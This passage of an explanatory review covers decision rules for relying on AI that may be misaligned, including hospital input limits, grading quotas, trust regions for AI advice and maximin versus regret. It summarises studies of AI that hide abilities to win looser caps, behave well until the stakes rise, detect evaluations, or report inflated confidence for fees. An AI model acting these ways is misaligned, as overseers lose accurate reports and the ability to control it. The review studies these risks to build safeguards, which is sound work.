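| 0.625 | 0.307 | 0.134 | 0.052 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 0.368 | 0.051 | 0.014 | 87% |
| 0.833 or more | AI not used | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At η = 0.5, where an unrestricted AI has no net value, the best limit removes 69 per cent of the possible loss but also gives up 44 per cent of the possible gain. This is better than giving up one per cent of the gain for each per cent of the loss removed, but the sacrifice is still large. At η = 0.75, a hospital still uses the AI, but for only about one patient in twenty.

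The limits also have to allow the decision to change. If every patient's chance of success stays on the same side of ½ whatever the inputs show, an aligned AI can't improve the decision and an adversarial one can only make it worse.

I would expect the limits to be hard to guarantee in practice.

Fudenberg and Liang assume that the supply of possible inputs is rich enough for the hospital to find or construct some with any limits it chooses, and they leave deriving limits from real data to later work. The hospital has to be sure that nothing in a set of clinical notes could push a patient's chance below 0.2, even though it uses the AI to find patterns that it can't find itself. If the AI can extract more from the notes than the hospital thought possible, the worst case is worse than the hospital calculated.

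### The order in which the hospital withdraws the AI

When there are several groups, a hospital that grows more cautious withdraws the AI from one group at a time. Fudenberg and Liang use three age groups. The last two columns of the table below come from their formulas.

| Age group | Share who benefit | Distance from ½ | Input limits start at η = | AI withdrawn at η = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
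| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The oldest patients lose the AI first and the youngest last, because the limit L can never be higher than p, the average for the group. Among the over-75s, even the tightest useful limit lets an adversarial AI treat patients with roughly a 10 per cent chance of success, for an average loss of 0.8 each. In the youngest group, the limit can rise almost to 4/9, where the average loss per badly chosen patient is only about 0.11. A correctly chosen patient is worth 1 in both groups.

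The cutoffs follow from the same comparison. As L approaches p, reliance is worthwhile only if 1 − η is greater than η(1 − 2p), which means η must be below 1/(2(1 − p)). For groups with p above ½, the cutoff is 1/(2p). Both cutoffs equal 1/(1 + 2δ), where δ is the distance between p and ½.

A cutoff of 0.90 overstates how useful the AI is to a cautious hospital. At η = 0.85 the hospital still relies on the AI for the youngest group, but the best design lets it pick fewer than 3 patients in 100. Under that design, an aligned AI would deliver about 6 per cent of the benefit it could deliver without limits.

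Unequal stakes limit reliance much further. If a wrong treatment does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the hospital should treat only patients whose chance of success exceeds 0.9, and groups are ordered by a rescaled distance from that threshold. For a group with p = 0.4, even the best input limits raise the cutoff only from 0.1 to about 0.17.

### Quotas over many decisions

A treatment rate is a kind of quota, and quotas can do much better when the agent is biased but not hostile. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) considers someone who delegates many decisions to an agent with unknown preferences and wants the best guarantee against the worst type of agent. In one example, a teacher grades a class and knows how good each student is, but the school doesn't know whether the teacher is lenient, harsh or biased in some more complicated way.

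Frankel's solution is a strict grading curve. The school decides in advance how many students get each grade, and the teacher only ranks them. A lenient teacher would like to give more A's, but once the number is fixed, agrees with the school that the best students should get them. Every type of teacher therefore ranks the class as the school would, which Frankel calls aligned delegation. More freedom would not improve the guarantee, because an extreme teacher would use it to push grades up or down regardless of how the students had done.

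In a 2011 draft, Frankel works out how much of the agent's knowledge a quota, such as a grading curve, preserves. Student quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the school wants each grade to match it. Its loss is the squared error. If the school ignores the teacher, it gives everyone ½ and loses 1/12 per student on average. With N students and the best curve, the loss falls to 1/(6(N + 1)). The school therefore keeps (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the gain it would get from a teacher who shared its aims. That share is zero with one student, a third with two, half with three and 98 per cent with 99.

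The figures are lower when the teacher has to grade each student before seeing the next, as an AI agent would if it handled requests as they arrived. The school then keeps 18.75 per cent of the benefit with two students and 30.5 per cent with three. It can do better if it knows that the teacher's bias is the same for every student, because it then only needs to fix the class average. If the teacher also sees the whole class before grading, the school keeps (N − 1)/N of the benefit with N students.

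The loss from this guarantee therefore falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows. But every teacher in Frankel's main results at least weakly prefers to give better students higher grades. An adversarial teacher would rank the class backwards. In the same example, the school's loss from a reversed ranking is (2N − 1)/(6(N + 1)) per student. Compared with ignoring the teacher, a reversed ranking loses exactly three times as much as an honest ranking gains, whatever the class size. With nine students, the honest ranking gains 0.067 per student and the reversed one loses 0.2.

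A school that feared such a teacher could set the grades closer together. This lowers the ratio of loss to gain towards one to one, the hospital's ratio without input limits, but never below it. A quota therefore protects well against an AI that approves too many requests, but much less well against one that deliberately approves the wrong ones.

### AIs that are only somewhat misaligned

Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work, but *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) includes it in a model. The right action is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI observes θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. For example, a purchasing agent might always want to spend a little more than the job needs. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between the AI's action and θ, and the designer can cap the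 action. If the AI is capable of any action and the designer knows b, the best cap is 1 − b when b is at most ½.

Under their payoff formula, a designer without the AI picks ½ and loses 1/12 on average. With the AI and the best cap, the average loss is b² − 4b³/3, where b is the AI's bias. An AI with a bias of 0.1 therefore provides 90 per cent of the benefit of a perfectly aligned one. At a bias of 0.25 it provides half, compared with a quarter if the designer sets no cap, and at ½ it provides nothing.

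The same formula gives the price of robustness, which is the share of the AI's benefit lost by designing for the worst case. If the designer knows only that the bias is between 0 and 0.25, maximin plans for 0.25 and sets the cap at 0.75. If the AI turns out to have no bias, this cap loses 6 per cent of the benefit. Extending the threat set to a bias of 0.5 lowers the cap to 0.5 and raises the loss with an unbiased AI to 50 per cent. Much of the benefit lost to caution in *Friend or Foe* comes from including an AI whose goal is the exact opposite of the hospital's.

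This fits a result by Herrmann, Chari and colleagues in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025). They prove that when an AI's values differ from the designer's but both face the same distribution of problems, handing it every problem is rational only if it is nearly perfectly aligned. Handing over particular types of problem can be rational even with moderate misalignment, if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the designer or can do enough that the designer can't.

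### A less hostile Nature

The hospital's worst case combines an adversarial AI with inputs that suit it perfectly. In an appendix to the 2025 version, Fudenberg and Liang separate the two by letting Nature, which chooses the inputs, be hostile or friendly independently of the AI. They use the set-up in which the AI reports success rates and the hospital acts on the report, for a single group with p below 1/3. The payoff is −p if Nature and the AI are both hostile, p if both are friendly, and 0 if only one is hostile. When only Nature is hostile, it makes the inputs useless, so the AI has nothing to report. When only the AI is hostile, Nature can arrange the inputs so that the only patients the AI could persuade the hospital to treat are ones who would benefit. The AI then does most harm by reporting that the inputs are uninformative.

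Let β be the weight on a hostile Nature. Reliance now gives −βp with an adversarial AI and (1 − β)p with an aligned one. Reliance is worthwhile when η, here the weight on an adversarial AI, is below 1 − β. A hospital fairly confident that its inputs are informative, with β = 0.2, would rely on the AI when η is below 0.8. If β were 0.8, it would rely on the AI only when η is below 0.2. The switch at ½ therefore results partly from assuming that the AI and Nature always act together.

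In the mixed cases, fixing the treatment rate exactly can also cause harm. Suppose p = 0.25, the hospital requires 25 treatments per 100 patients, and the inputs are useless. Even an aligned AI then has to choose patients at random, and on average it harms about 19 and helps about 6. For groups with p below ½, the hospital could avoid this by making the rate a maximum. The best and worst payoffs would stay the same, and an aligned AI with useless inputs could leave everyone untreated.

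### Learning from tests and experience

*Friend or Foe* describes a single decision. A real hospital would see how its patients fared and could withdraw the AI after bad results, so early reliance would have some value as a test. But early reliance could also harm patients, and an adversarial AI might behave well until the stakes were higher.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, studies tests that the AI cannot tell apart from real tasks. Fudenberg and Liang summarise the result: if the AI has imperfect recall and the designer can run enough tests, the designer does as well as with an aligned AI. Misaligned AIs either slip up during a test or behave well to avoid detection. Such tests are hard to build, since Bergemann and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models distinguish evaluations from deployment well above chance.

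Their own model deals with tests of ability, in which an AI can hide abilities but cannot fake them. If more capable AIs are less biased, the designer can use the test results to set each AI's cap and do as well as a designer who knew the bias. If more capable AIs are more biased, the designer would want to cap them more tightly, but they could underperform on the test to get looser caps. A single cap for every AI then does just as well as caps based on the test.

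## How much of an AI's advice can be used if it is probably aligned?

A hospital that cannot tell whether its AI is aligned may still be willing to estimate the probability that it is. In the March 2026 version of *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin work out how someone should use an AI adviser's reports given that probability, α. An aligned adviser reports truthfully, and a misaligned one may report anything. The user makes the final decision, so a false report does harm only if she acts on it.

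The best way of using the advice is the one that maximises

α × (expected payoff from truthful reports) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that false reports could cause).

Here 1 − α replaces the Hurwicz weight, but α is a claim about the world that can be wrong. The bad case is also milder than in Fudenberg and Liang's model, because the user knows how good the adviser's information is and only the reports can be adversarial.

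### Following moderate reports and clipping extreme ones

A report is a probability, such as a 0.95 chance that a patient is sick. Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal way of using such reports is equivalent to setting a trust region. The user takes any report inside the region at face value and combines it with her own information by Bayes' rule. If a report falls outside the region, she replaces it with the nearest edge. With a region from 0.36 to 0.64, she would treat 0.95 as 0.64.

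Treating a report of 0.95 as 0.64 is better than discarding it. A misaligned adviser can send any message, so the harm it can do depends only on which responses the user is ever willing to make. If she is willing to act on 0.64, a misaligned adviser can already get that response by reporting 0.64, so letting it get the same response by reporting 0.95 adds no harm. An aligned adviser that reports 0.95 has strong evidence that the patient is sick, and acting on 0.64 uses some of that evidence.

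The user can safely accept moderate reports because a misaligned adviser has no reason to send them. It does the most harm by moving her to one end of the range, since that is always the farthest it can move her from the truth. Accepting moderate reports therefore helps her if the adviser is aligned and does no harm if it isn't.

The remaining choice is how wide to make the region. A wider region lets through more of an aligned adviser's evidence, but it also lets a misaligned adviser push the user further. Extending it close to 0 or 1 does more harm than good, because an aligned adviser is rarely that sure, while a misaligned one could claim to be sure every time.

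When there are more than two possible answers, "nearest" needs a definition. Dworczak and Smolin measure the distance between a belief μ and a report m by the payoff the user loses if she acts on m when μ is correct, which is called a Bregman distance. The user can always choose a region that is in one piece, but it may have an awkward shape, and Dworczak and Smolin don't expect a tractable description of it in general.

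### A doctor with a second opinion

Dworczak and Smolin use the example of a doctor deciding whether to send a patient for further tests. Half the patients are sick. The doctor interviews the patient and forms a belief θ, the probability that the patient is sick, and an AI examines an x-ray and forms its own belief μ. Each belief is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the two are independent given the patient's true condition. In the simplest case, which they label r = 1, the doctor gains 1 for testing a sick patient or not testing a healthy one, and 0 otherwise. Her expected payoff is then the share of patients for whom she makes the right decision.

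If she accepts μ, Bayes' rule tells her to order tests when θ is at least 1 − μ. High values of θ are more common among sick patients, so she catches a sick patient with probability 1 − (1 − μ)² and spares a healthy one with probability 1 − μ². Her expected payoff is

U(μ) = μ[1 − (1 − μ)²] + (1 − μ)[1 − μ²] = 1 − μ(1 − μ).

Without the AI, μ stays at ½ and she gets 75 per cent of patients right. With an aligned AI that she trusts completely, the average of U(μ) is 5/6, or 83.3 per cent, a gain of 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points. If she acts on a report m when the AI's real belief is μ, she loses (μ − m)².

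The trust region is symmetric here, running from m to 1 − m, and both of its possible losses follow from that squared distance. With an aligned AI, the doctor loses accuracy only when she clips a report, and the average loss is 2m³/3. A misaligned AI sends her to whichever edge is further from its real belief, for an average loss of (2/3)[(1 − m)³ − (½ − m)³]. Weighting the two losses by α and 1 − α and choosing m to minimise the total gives

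αm² = (1 − α)(¾ − m).

Solving for m produces Dworczak and Smolin's closed form for α above ½:

m = [√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / (2α).

The value lost to robustness is 2m³/3. An aligned AI is worth 1/12, so the share lost is 8m³. The trust regions in the table below come from the paper's formula. The other columns are calculated from the paper's payoffs and do not appear in the paper.

| Alignment probability (α) | Trust region | Patients right if aligned | Patients right if misaligned | Share of an aligned AI's value lost |
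|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | AI ignored | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 77.3% | 72.2% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 80.2% | 66.1% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 82.4% | 55.1% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 83.3% | 36.6% | 0.4% |

The share of usefulness lost falls faster than the chance of misalignment. When α rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the chance of misalignment falls by a factor of 10, while the share lost falls by a factor of about 24. A doctor who is nearly sure the AI is aligned clips only the most extreme reports, and moves those only slightly.

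At α = 0.75, trusting the AI completely would be worse than accepting the 37 per cent loss. A misaligned AI could then claim to be certain of the wrong answer every time, and the doctor would get only 25 per cent of patients right. Trusting it completely beats having no AI only if α is above 6/7 (about 0.86). With the trust region, the AI helps at any α above ½.

The edges of the region also agree with ordinary Bayesian reasoning. If 1,000 doctors at α = 0.75 each get one report from a different AI, about 270 of them get a report above 0.64 from an aligned AI, and those AIs' average belief is 0.82. Another 125 get a report above 0.64 from a misaligned AI, and those AIs' average real belief is 0.25. The average belief across both groups is 0.64. A doctor who expected misaligned AIs to behave this way, and to spread their false reports suitably over the high range, would reach the edge of the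 region by updating her beliefs, so she wouldn't need to commit to the rule in advance.

With this region, the AI can't determine the decision alone. Even if it reports that the patient is certainly sick, the doctor skips the tests when her own belief is below 0.36. Dworczak and Smolin point out that hospitals often use imaging AI in a similar way, as a second reader or to decide which scans a radiologist sees first.

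The paper also considers a doctor for whom finding a sick patient matters more than sparing a healthy one. Her trust region shifts upward, so she believes high reports more readily and low ones less. The shift can be very small. If finding a sick patient is worth nine times as much as sparing a healthy one, then at α = 0.75 the paper's equations give a shift from 0.360–0.640 to only about 0.363–0.643. The doctor's extra concern mostly leads her to order tests at a lower probability of sickness, which she would do whoever advised her.

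### When advice is worth nothing

Below α = ½, the doctor ignores the AI because a misaligned adviser can cancel out an aligned one. If half of all advisers always answer a yes-or-no question correctly and the other half always answer it wrongly, a "yes" is equally likely whether the truth is yes or no. If more than half are misaligned, the misaligned ones can produce the same result by lying only some of the time.

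Dworczak and Smolin define the minimal viable alignment as the highest α at which this jamming works. Any user for whom a little more information always helps can guarantee herself some gain from the adviser if α is above that level, but not otherwise.

Jamming is harder when there are more possible answers. Suppose that one of N servers has failed, each with equal probability, and the adviser knows which. To make the reports uninformative, a misaligned adviser has to keep each server's probability of being named the same whichever server has failed. An aligned adviser names the failed server, so when server 3 has failed, it is named with probability at least α, the probability that the adviser is aligned. Server 3 must therefore also be named with probability at least α when any other server has failed, and the same applies to all N servers. The N probabilities add up to 1, so Nα can be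 at most 1, and a misaligned adviser can't jam the signal if α is above 1/N.

Suppose one of ten servers is faulty, a technician has time to inspect only one, and her adviser is aligned with probability α = 0.2. She finds the fault 10 per cent of the time by guessing and at least 20 per cent of the time by following the adviser. Following it completely is also her best cautious policy, so she loses nothing by being cautious if the adviser is aligned.

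Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible answers, the threshold can lie anywhere from 1/N to ½, depending on what the adviser knows, so having many possible answers doesn't guarantee a low threshold. In one of their examples, the adviser's possible beliefs lie symmetrically around a central point, so every belief has an opposite. A misaligned adviser can cancel each report by sending it whenever it believes the opposite, which keeps the threshold at ½ regardless of the number of possible answers.

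Crossing the threshold does not guarantee a large gain either. At α = 0.6, the doctor can expect to get at least 75.3 per cent of patients right, compared with 75 per cent on her own, and a guaranteed gain that small would hardly justify a hospital buying the system.

### All or nothing with two actions

The doctor's trust region widens gradually because she can adjust her response to the report by degrees. She has only two actions, but a higher report lowers the value of θ at which she orders tests. A user with two actions and no information of her own can only obey the adviser or ignore it.

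Consider a company with an AI reviewer that advises whether to accept each proposed change to its billing software. Rejecting a change is worth 0. Let G be the average gain per proposed change from accepting all those the reviewer knows to be good, and L the average loss from accepting all those it knows to be bad. Dworczak and Smolin show that the company should follow every recommendation if α is above

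max(L, G) / (L + G)

and ignore them all if α is below it.

Suppose 80 per cent of the changes gain 1 each and the other 20 per cent lose 6 each, so G = 0.8 and L = 1.2. Without the reviewer, the company rejects everything, because accepting everything would lose 0.4 per change. Following an aligned reviewer's advice gains 0.8 per change, and following a misaligned one that recommends exactly the bad changes loses 1.2. The advice is worth following if 0.8α is greater than 1.2(1 − α), so the threshold is α = 0.6. At α = 0.59 the company ignores the advice and forgoes the full 0.8 that an aligned reviewer would add, while at α = 0.61 it follows the advice and forgoes none of it. If each bad change lost 36 instead of 6, L would be 7.2 and the threshold would rise to 0.9.

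A limit on how often the adviser can recommend action would lower the threshold. In Fudenberg and Liang's hospital example, 40 per cent of one group would benefit from treatment. The formula gives a threshold of 0.6 for this group, because a misaligned adviser could have the other 60 patients in every 100 treated. Limiting treatment to 40 patients in every 100 lowers the threshold to 0.5, because it makes the possible gain and loss equal.

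Guarding against a misaligned AI can sacrifice more of an aligned AI's value when the user has good information of her own. If the doctor in the triage example had no belief θ, G and L would be equal and she would follow the AI completely at any α above ½. At α = 0.75 she would lose none of an aligned AI's value, while the doctor with her own reading loses 37 per cent of it. The doctor with her own reading is more cautious because she would get 75 per cent of patients right on her own and could do worse by following a misaligned AI.

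### Advisers with aims of their own

A worst-case rule assumes that a misaligned AI wants the user to do badly, but it may want something else. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) find that even a user who knows what the AI wants may get very little from its advice. Their user has to guess a string of 0s and 1s, and the AI wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. She knows both this goal and how the AI chooses its messages.

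Suppose a single software change has a 30 per cent chance of being good and an AI is trying to get it accepted. Without the AI's advice, the user rejects the change and is right 70 per cent of the time. The AI's best policy is to recommend every good change and three-sevenths of the bad ones. It then recommends 60 per cent of changes, and half of those are good, just enough for the user to accept them. She rejects the other 40 per cent, all of which are bad. She is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the AI has raised the acceptance rate from zero to 60 per cent.

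Yachbes and Tardos prove that the user gains nothing from the AI's advice whenever the bits are independent of each other. A user who wrongly assumed the AI was hostile and ignored it would then do exactly as well as one who knew its aims. If the bits are correlated, the AI can't tailor its message to each one separately, and the message can give the user some useful information. Even then, the advice removes at most half of the errors she would make on her own.

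An adviser that only wants people to use it can make its reports much less informative. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent reports how confident it is. In the paper's two-period model, a fee-seeking agent never reports honestly in equilibrium, because a user who believed the reports were honest would blame every failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without penalty.

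The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In another test, with multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model had to judge its own chances. Of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 0.90 or above, 86.8 per cent were correct when the researchers simply asked for its confidence, and 74.0 per cent were correct when its fee depended on the confidence it reported.

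A user could adjust such reports by reading anything from 0.90 upward as 0.74. This would correct the exaggeration on average but not show her which confident answers were wrong. Arghal and colleagues calculate from the reporting behaviour in the first experiment that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68 per cent of what she would gain from an honest agent. Of that loss, 71 per cent comes from information the reports no longer contain, so she can't recover it even if she knows exactly how the agent exaggerates.

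### If α is wrong or changes over time

Dworczak and Smolin assume that the user knows α, the probability that the AI is aligned. A doctor who overestimates α can end up worse off than with no AI. By the figures in the triage table, a doctor who uses the region set for α = 0.9 does worse than one who ignores the AI if the true probability is below about 0.73 and a misaligned AI gives the most harmful advice it can. For the region set for α = 0.75, the threshold is about 0.63.

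If the doctor's evidence supports only a range for α, the cautious choice is to use the lowest value, since any rule does at least as well with truthful reports as with the most harmful ones. If she knew only that α was at least 0.75, she would therefore lose 37 per cent of an aligned AI's value, even if the AI was certain to be aligned. Evidence that α was at least 0.9 would reduce the loss to 11 per cent.

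Some methods don't use α. According to the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), designers of algorithms that use untrusted predictions commonly fix a trust parameter in advance. They then prove one guarantee for perfect predictions and another that holds however bad the predictions are. The survey also notes that even the best pair of guarantees may reveal little about how an algorithm performs when predictions are only slightly wrong.

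*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to long sequences of decisions. Its rule is to follow the guidance blindly with a fixed probability τ and otherwise do what a standard algorithm would do without it. One problem it studies is caching, in which a computer has to decide which items to drop from a small, fast memory so that the items it needs are rarely missing. With room for 1,000 items and τ = ½, the paper's formulas limit the number of misses to 4 times the minimum possible if all the guidance is good and about 30 times if it is all bad, plus a fixed constant. As τ approaches zero, both multiples approach about 15.

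These guarantees hold without any estimate of how often the guidance is bad. For guidance that is sometimes good and sometimes harmful, Dallot and colleagues assume that it is good or harmful at random, independently at each step. That assumption fits an error-prone predictor better than a model with lasting aims of its own. For such a model, only the limit for entirely bad guidance would safely apply.

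A user who makes many decisions could also try to learn α from experience, but a misaligned adviser may behave well for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people who earn trust by being reliable and may later find it profitable to exploit that trust. If a misaligned AI would give honest advice on its first 100 cases, the doctor can learn nothing from 100 good results about whether it is aligned. If she still raised α from 0.75 to 0.99 and widened the region to match, a misaligned AI that then began to mislead her could reduce her accuracy to 36.6 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent under the narrower region.

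### From advice to action

Dworczak and Smolin's optimism about using AI in high-stakes settings depends on a person keeping the final say. An agent that edits a live system can do damage before anyone can limit its changes. For such cases, they suggest a version of the trust region in which the AI decides freely within an approved range. The system automatically cuts back anything more extreme or sends it for further tests, a second reading or human approval. They also suggest applying the same rule between the parts of a larger AI system, so that an error in one part can't cause an extreme action in another.

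This works most naturally when the AI's output is a number. For example, a company can cut an order for 400 units to 40. It is less obvious what a moderate version of a software change would be, and making half of a change may be more dangerous than making all of it. For work like this, the company would probably have to rely on the approval step and accept its delays.

The user's own information also has to stay separate from the AI's. In *Robust Trust* the user never gains by telling the AI what she privately knows, which is a restriction for an agent that needs context to do its work. The triage calculation also assumes that the doctor's belief and the AI's are independent given the patient's condition. If both rely on the same feature of the x-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that when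 there is this kind of overlap, trusting the AI somewhat less can sometimes protect accuracy. Training the AI to supply what the person lacks can also make the pair more accurate, even if the AI becomes no more accurate on its own.

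## Would minimising regret or maximising expected value choose differently?

The doctor in *Robust Trust* has to estimate how likely her AI is to be aligned. The billing company needed no such estimate to choose sealed access under maximin, but that choice loses 70 units if its model is aligned. If the company minimised regret, it would choose gated access, where the loss is 20. It would also choose gated access if it maximised expected value, unless it put the chance of an adversarial model below about 1 per cent or above about 55 per cent.

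According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. All three of the company's designs pass that test. Theorists disagree about how to choose among the options that pass.

### Wald's case for maximin

The statistician Wald (1950) gives the classic defence of maximin in *Statistical Decision Functions*, where he treats a decision as a game against Nature. The experimenter picks a procedure and Nature picks the true state of the world, each without seeing the other's choice. Wald concedes that Nature hardly wants the experimenter to lose, but thinks it "perhaps not unreasonable" for someone who can't see Nature's choice to act as if it did. He recommends maximin when a prior (a probability distribution over the possible states) does not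 exist or is unknown.

In many such games, including the billing example, neither player gains by finding out the other's strategy. An adversarial model that reads the company's security policy still can't reduce the payoff of sealed access below 20, and a company that learned its model was adversarial would still choose sealed access.

Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Individual Decision Making under Uncertainty*, think the picture of a hostile Nature often misleads. Two hostile players have reason to be cautious because each expects caution from the other, but this reason doesn't apply when the opponent is Nature. In their example, one option yields 0 or 100, depending on the state, and another yields 1 either way. Maximin ranks the sure 1 higher, and would still do so if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. Critics of the rule accept this choice against a conscious adversary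 and reject it otherwise. By Shlegeris's distinction between what a model does and how it came about, the billing company is partly facing such an adversary and partly not.

Wald also shows that, under fairly weak conditions, a maximin choice is the best choice under the prior least favourable to the decision maker. For the billing company, that prior gives the adversarial model a probability of 1, so a company following maximin chooses as if it were certain that its model is hostile.

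### Minimising regret

Lecture slides from cemmap, a British research centre for econometrics, quote the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint of 1951 that Wald's rule is "ultra-pessimistic". Savage added that it can lead someone to go on acting in complete ignorance however much relevant evidence comes in. His alternative was to minimise the largest regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best design available for the model the company turns out to have:

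regret of d with m = (highest V(d′, m) over all available designs d′) − V(d, m).

The best available payoffs are 100 with the aligned model, 70 with the careless one and 20 with the adversarial one.

| Design | Aligned model | Careless model | Adversarial model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 0 | 30 | 920 | 920 |
| Gated access | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Sealed access | 70 | 42 | 0 | 70 |

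The company chooses gated access. Whichever model it has, gated access is never more than 40 units worse than the best option. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes such a choice as "uniformly nearest to optimal". The company would switch to sealed access only if an adversarial model could cause a loss of more than 50 units under gated access, instead of 20.

Luce and Raiffa give an argument for counting this way. Suppose someone will get a $10 bonus if a particular state is true, whatever they choose. The bonus can't make one option better than another, so it shouldn't affect the decision. Maximin fails this test in the billing example. If an insurer promised the company 60 units whenever its model proved adversarial, under any design, the payoffs with that model would rise to −840, 40 and 80. The worst outcome of gated access would then be 40, while the worst outcome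 of sealed access would be 28, which now occurs with the careless model. Under maximin the company would switch to gated access because of a payment it gets either way, although the payment would leave the regrets unchanged.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a similar problem in planning energy systems. If every option does badly in one disaster scenario, a planner who minimises the maximum cost picks whichever is slightly less bad there, and may forgo large savings in every other scenario. They also compared this rule with minimising the maximum regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the maximum cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the maximum regret gave 0.329. By calculation, a planner who knew the scenarios were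 equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325. Minimising maximum regret therefore avoided about four-fifths of the extra cost without using the probabilities. But chance picked the scenarios in this test, so it provides little evidence about cases where an opponent picks them.

Minimising regret also assumes that equal differences in payoff matter equally. Luce and Raiffa quote the statistician Herman Chernoff, who doubted that a fall in payoff from 5 to 3 must matter as much as a fall from 11 to 9. With an adversarial model, sealed access gains 20 and gated access loses 20, a difference of 40 units. The 50-unit difference with an aligned model only separates a very useful agent from a less useful one. A company that could survive missing gains but not actual losses shouldn't compare these differences unit for unit, unless its payoff figures already allow for that.

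### Maximising expected value

Under the Bayesian rule, the company gives each model a probability and chooses the design with the highest expected payoff. Let q be the probability that the model is adversarial. Suppose the company thinks that any other model has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and a 20 per cent chance of being careless. With a model that isn't adversarial, the three designs then average 88, 78 and 29.6, and the expected payoffs are:

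- open access: 88(1 − q) − 900q = 88 − 988q
- gated access: 78(1 − q) − 20q = 78 − 98q
- sealed access: 29.6(1 − q) + 20q = 29.6 − 9.6q

Open and gated access break even at q = 10/890, or about 1.1 per cent. Gated and sealed access break even at q = 48.4/88.4, or about 55 per cent.

| Probability of an adversarial model (q) | Open access | Gated access | Sealed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0 | 78.0 | 29.6 |
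| 1% | 78.1 | 77.0 | 29.5 |
| 2% | 68.2 | 76.0 | 29.4 |
| 10% | −10.8 | 68.2 | 28.6 |
| 20% | −109.6 | 58.4 | 27.7 |
| 60% | −504.8 | 19.2 | 23.8 |

A company loses much more by underestimating q than by overestimating it. Opening access when q is really 10 per cent gives up 79 units on average, while gating the agent when q is really zero gives up 10.

The main argument for the Bayesian rule is that anyone who breaks it must also break some condition that looks hard to reject. Luce and Raiffa present a theorem of this kind, whose conditions include never choosing a dominated option, never switching to a rejected option because a new one was added, and treating a coin toss between two best options as just as good as either. Together with a few others, these conditions imply that there is some prior under which every option the person chooses has the highest expected payoff. In 1954 Savage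 went further and derived both the probabilities and the values of the outcomes from a person's preferences alone.

On this view, declining to state a probability only hides it. Luce and Raiffa discuss a quiz contestant who can stop at $32,000 or risk it for $64,000. If he goes on, an observer can say he acts as if his chance of answering correctly were above a certain figure. Similarly, if the payoff table is right, a manager who says nobody can estimate the probability that the AI is hostile, and then seals off the agent, has acted as if that probability were at least 55 per cent.

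But this inference could be wrong, because the contestant's choice would also fit a Hurwicz rule, which uses no probabilities, as Luce and Raiffa note. A company using that rule would choose sealed access if it put a weight above 5/9 on the worst outcome. One decision therefore can't show whether a company is pessimistic about its model or just averse to bad outcomes.

### Using a range of priors

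In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who have too little information to justify a single prior. Someone using the rule keeps a set of priors, calculates an option's expected payoff under each, and judges the option by the lowest result.

Valuing a bet by its lowest expected payoff accounts for a well-known puzzle. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either wins $100. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to name. No single prior explains this, because under any prior at least one colour has an even chance or better in the second urn, and betting on that colour there would be at least as good as betting on the first urn. Under the lowest-payoff rule, someone who thinks every proportion possible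 would value a bet on the first urn at $50 and a bet on the second at $0.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's result depends mainly on two axioms. The first is that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, since mixing hedges against the unknown. The second is that mixing each of two options with the same certain outcome doesn't change which is better. The full Bayesian theory requires this for mixtures with any third option, which would rule out a preference for hedging.

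Suppose the company knows only that q is between 2 and 20 per cent. The lowest expected payoffs are −109.6 for open access, 58.4 for gated and 27.7 for sealed, so the company chooses gated access. As with the doctor's range for α, only the most pessimistic value affects the choice, so the company would seal the agent if it couldn't rule out values of q above 55 per cent.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes this test from a stricter one, under which an option must do better than its rival for every prior in the set. Gated access also passes the stricter test if the priors range from 2 to 20 per cent, but not if they range from 0.5 to 20 per cent, because open access is ahead by about 5.5 units at 0.5 per cent. The lowest-payoff rule still leads to gated access, because gated access is ahead by 168 units at 20 per cent.

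A company can also apply regret to a range of priors, comparing each design with the best one for each value of q. This can change the choice when the range is very wide. If q could be anything from 0 to 70 per cent, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule selects sealed access, whose lowest expected payoff is 22.9, compared with 9.4 for gated access. But sealed access could fall 58 units short of the best design, if q were zero, while gated access could never fall short by more than 13.5, so a company minimising regret would choose gated access.

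#### One prior and an arbitrary adversary

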